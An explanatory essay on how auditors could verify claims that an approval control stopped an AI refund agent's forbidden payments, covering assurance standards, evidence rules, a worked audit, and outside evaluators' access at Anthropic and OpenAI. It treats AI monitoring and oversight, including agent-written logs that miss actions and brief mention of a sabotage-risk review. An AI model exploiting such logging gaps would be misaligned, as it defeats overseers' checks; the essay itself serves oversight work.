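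A second standard, ISA 315, covers audits of financial accounts. It separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record). To test occurrence, an auditor starts from an entry in the books and looks for the event. To test completeness, the auditor starts from an outside source, such as a bank's confirmation, and looks for the entry. Prevention claims depend mostly on completeness, since the main worry is an event that was never recorded. Zhao points out that agents make this test harder, because by default only the agent records each thing it does, whereas a company's bank keeps its own record of the company's payments.

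### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level" and states an opinion, such as "every refund had a prior approval". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests the claim is wrong. The standard doesn't set a percentage for either level.

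A limited-assurance conclusion typically begins "nothing has come to our attention". Its value depends on how likely the auditor's procedures were to find a problem, just as the value of a log with no recorded incidents depends on how likely the log was to capture one.

The two levels also differ in how closely the auditor must examine the log. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires the auditor to evaluate the controls over the information behind the claim and to confirm, by more than asking staff, that the operator has put them in place. The auditor must also test whether those controls worked if the audit relies on them, or if other procedures alone couldn't provide enough evidence. A claim that rests on the absence of log entries seems to meet both conditions, so the auditor would have to test whether the logging worked.

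For limited assurance, the auditor only has to "consider the process" that produced the information. The auditor could read a description of the logging software, find nothing odd, and pass a log that is missing half its entries. The standard requires limited assurance to be meaningful, and a careful auditor would do more. But a buyer can't tell how careful the auditor was without reading the list of procedures.

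### One date or a whole period

Software companies more often show their customers a SOC 2 report. An independent accountant writes it after examining a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

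Suppose an approval service enforces its rules on 1 July, and an engineer switches it to monitor mode on 2 July. A Type 1 report dated 1 July would be accurate but would provide no evidence about the rest of the quarter. A Type 2 report might reveal the change, depending on what the auditor tested and when. A single test during the period could miss an intermittent fault, like the one in Copilot Studio's audit log.

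A clean Type 2 report doesn't prove that no denied payment executed, because a control can fail in a case the auditor didn't sample. The firm also writes the description of its own controls, so a buyer should check that the description includes the approval service.

### When a court accepts a missing record

US courts have their own test for silence. They generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. According to the text in the U.S. Code (2011), someone with knowledge must have made the record or supplied its contents at about the time of the event, and the business must make such records as a regular practice. A custodian or another qualified witness must show this in testimony or a certificate.

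Rule 803(7) extends the exception to missing entries. A party may offer a missing entry as proof that something didn't happen if the business regularly kept a record of that kind of thing, unless the other side shows that the records are untrustworthy. The other side has had that burden since a 2014 amendment. North Carolina's version, which the UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]* reproduces, also requires that the business regularly preserved the records, which would matter to a firm that lost a log in a storage migration.

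A treatise chapter, vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records*, gives the example of a stolen rental car. To show that no customer had rented the car at the time, the prosecution can call a witness who searched the company's computer and found no rental. The rule's drafters reasoned that if something would ordinarily appear in a record and doesn't, the omission is "satisfactory evidence of its nonexistence".

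The word "ordinarily" matters here. The UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* opens with the question of whether a lack of North Carolina criminal appeals citing these rules would prove that nobody uses them. It wouldn't, because appeal judgments don't mention every piece of evidence that a trial court admitted.

For an agent's log, the condition about regular records serves roughly the same purpose as coverage in Zhao's proofs, but it is less strict. If an operator's harness logs every tool call, the operator could offer the absence of a refund entry as evidence that no refund happened. If the harness were SWE-agent, the opponent could reply that its logs are known to omit tool calls.

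The rule governs only whether a court may consider the missing entry. The judge or jury then decides how much it proves, and in most civil cases a claim need only be more likely true than not. A court could therefore rely on a clean log from the operator alone, even though Zhao would call the claim undecidable. An operator may need less evidence for a lawsuit than for a clean audit.

### Auditing a claim about the third quarter

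Suppose a firm claims that no denied payment executed in the third quarter of 2026. Its support agent proposes refunds, an approval service decides on them, and Stripe pays them. An auditor could work through the claim like this, with invented figures:

1. Agree the rule with the firm. The claim becomes "every refund that started from the firm's Stripe accounts between 1 July and 30 September had a prior approval for that charge and amount, under version 5 of the refund rules". The rule should also cover edge cases, such as a request that the service denied on 30 September and Stripe paid on 1 October. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to ask whether anyone knows of actual or suspected intentional violations, and this is a good moment to do it.
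2. Map the routes. List every way a refund can start, including the agent's tool, scheduled jobs and Stripe's own website, and get a list from Stripe of every key and login that could have started one.
3. Test the log. Send harmless requests that the service should approve and others that it should deny, and check that each decision appears in its log.
4. Obtain an independent record. Export the refund list from Stripe directly, instead of accepting a spreadsheet from the team that runs the agent.
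5. Reconcile the two records in both directions, by matching every refund to an approval and every approval to a refund.
6. Sample what the matching can't check. A match shows that an approval exists, but not that the service applied version 5 correctly, so draw 60 approvals at random and apply the rules again by hand.
7. Run seeded tests. Plant forbidden requests on every route, then look for both the denial and any payment at Stripe.
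8. Write the opinion after 14 November, when any refund still pending from September will have gone through or failed.

These steps are in logical rather than chronological order. The auditor has to run the tests in steps 3 and 7 during the quarter, because a test in October is weak evidence about July. Collecting the records should also start in July, before any reach their retention limits and are deleted. A firm that hires its auditor in October can still get an opinion, but the auditor will have to work with whatever the firm kept.

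Suppose Stripe lists 8,391 refunds for the quarter, the approval service lists 8,400 approvals, and every refund has a matching approval. The nine unmatched approvals don't contradict the claim. The auditor should still find out whether the agent never sent those refunds or Stripe's export left them out, because an export that can omit an approved refund can also omit an unapproved one. When two sources disagree, the IAASB requires the auditor to work out what further checks would resolve the difference and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

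A sample can't replace the full matching. If exactly one of the 8,391 refunds lacked an approval, a random sample of 60 would include it only about 0.7% of the time. Even if all 60 sampled approvals are correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 4.9%, or roughly 400 approvals. A sample may be enough to judge whether the service usually applies the rules properly, but not to support a claim that something never happened.

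If Stripe pays one of the planted requests, the firm may argue that the payment doesn't count because the auditor sent the request. The agreed rule should settle this in advance. The payment should probably count, since the approval service treated the auditor like any other customer and the money went out without an approval.

Accountants also normally disregard errors too small to change a reader's decision, a principle they call materiality. Zhao's method does not apply this principle, so a single €4 refund that executed after being denied would make the claim "No denied payment executed" false. A firm that wants some tolerance has to write it into the claim, for example by claiming that unapproved refunds totaled less than €1,000.

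### Wording the opinion

The three verdicts correspond roughly to conclusions that accountants already give. A supported claim gets an unmodified conclusion, a contradicted one gets an adverse conclusion, and an undecidable one gets a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to conclude anything. If the claim is supported, the opinion might read:

> In our opinion, every refund that started from the firm's two Stripe accounts between 1 July and 30 September 2026 was approved in advance for that charge and amount, under version 5 of the refund rules. We obtained the list of 8,391 refunds from Stripe and matched each one to the approval service's log, which we tested every month. This opinion does not cover disputed charges, bank transfers or store credit. We did not assess whether the approval service prevented any loss.

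If a denied refund went out, it might read:

> In our opinion, the claim is false. On 20 August 2026, Stripe paid a €400 refund that the approval service had denied eleven minutes earlier. The service's log is complete for that day and contains no approval for this refund. The other 8,390 refunds in the quarter each had a prior approval. We examined only refunds through the firm's two Stripe accounts, and we did not establish who sent the request or why.

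If the firm lost part of the approval log, it might read:

> We express no opinion on the claim. The firm lost the approval service's log for 12 August 2026 from 09:00 to 15:00, and Stripe paid 31 refunds that started in those hours. We could not determine whether the service had approved them, but could have done so with a second copy of the log. The other 8,360 refunds in the quarter each had a prior approval. We examined only refunds through the firm's two Stripe accounts.

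None of these uses the word "prevented". An auditor who includes an estimate of the losses averted should put it in a separate paragraph, with its margin of error and the comparison it is based on.

For limited assurance, the auditor would weaken the first opinion to "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that any refund lacked a prior approval". The second would hardly change, because the auditor has found the violation and can describe it.

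A firm that receives the third opinion may want to exclude the six hours from 09:00 to 15:00 on 12 August from its claim. This can be honest, and an auditor may give a qualified conclusion that supports the claim except for those hours, if that would still be useful to its readers. But under ISAE 3000, an auditor can't agree to new terms without a reasonable justification or disregard evidence gathered before the change. A firm that has just learned of the €400 refund therefore can't solve the problem by leaving August out of its claim.

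### Access to the largest AI companies

An auditor of refunds can usually get the necessary records, because Stripe keeps its own records and the firm wants the opinion. Outsiders who examine the companies that build the leading models have to negotiate what they may see and publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because of concerns about trade secrets.

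#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

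METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

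Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. Readers were better placed in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That report had five redactions, and METR had read the hidden text. It judged that disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. An auditor of refunds could do the same for any customer data that a firm removes from the published opinion.

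#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms that two of these organisations have published are narrower than Anthropic's.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have staff at OpenAI for six weeks from early December to review the company's internal alignment evaluations. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff can use a handful of models and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will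 receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work in public.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships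 over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

Redacting a report makes the evaluator's conclusion harder for readers to check, but doesn't affect how well founded it is. Denying the evaluator access to material such as a Slack archive weakens the conclusion itself, because the evaluator may never learn what was missing. The right to report a refused request helps only with material the evaluator knew to ask for.

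According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also asks for time to fix what assessors find before they publish. Allowing that time makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but it would be a poor reason to delay an opinion on whether a control worked last quarter, since a repair can't change whether it did.

#### Who pays

METR says it is funded by donations, though AI companies have supplied it with access and model usage. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

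A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

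Gyges' point about authority seems the most serious, because readers can allow for a tie that METR discloses but not for a report it never got to write. Accountants are no better placed financially, since the firm under audit usually picks and pays them, but professional rules protect them. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to follow an ethics code that covers independence, to check the interests and relationships of any outside expert the auditor brings in, and to refuse a job that the client's restrictions would make pointless. An embedded evaluator can also refuse, but would then lose access.

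None of the published plans is designed to establish whether a particular control stopped a particular action. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest, proposing that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. If a developer wrote such a claim about one of its controls, specifying the policy, period and records, an embedded evaluator could audit it much like the refund claim.

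### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. Regulation 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that handles ordinary refunds probably falls into neither group.

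Zhao points out that Article 12, even where it applies, doesn't identify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A system could meet the duty to record events with a log that only its own harness writes. Zhao's proofs imply that such a log could never support a claim that nothing forbidden happened.

Two draft standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. The European standards bodies listed prEN 18229-1, on the same subject, as "under approval" in late September. Zhao couldn't obtain either text, so it isn't yet clear whether they require a second writer. NIST's draft guidance on AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers only models and data sets and leaves whole systems for later, so it has no field for an approval service. Zhao suggests that such guidance should have each deployment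 name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law doesn't cover a business that runs a refund agent on another company's model. Even for the developers it covers, the audit requirement doesn't by itself oblige them to show that a specific control stopped a specific action.

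None of these laws and drafts appears to require an operator to prove that a control prevented anything, so a buyer who wants such proof has to ask for it in the contract. Zhao advises buyers to have the vendor name the writer of each record and to ask whether the buyer or an auditor it appoints can obtain those records. The contract should also let the auditor plant tests and collect copies from the first day of the period, because the auditor can't do either retroactively.
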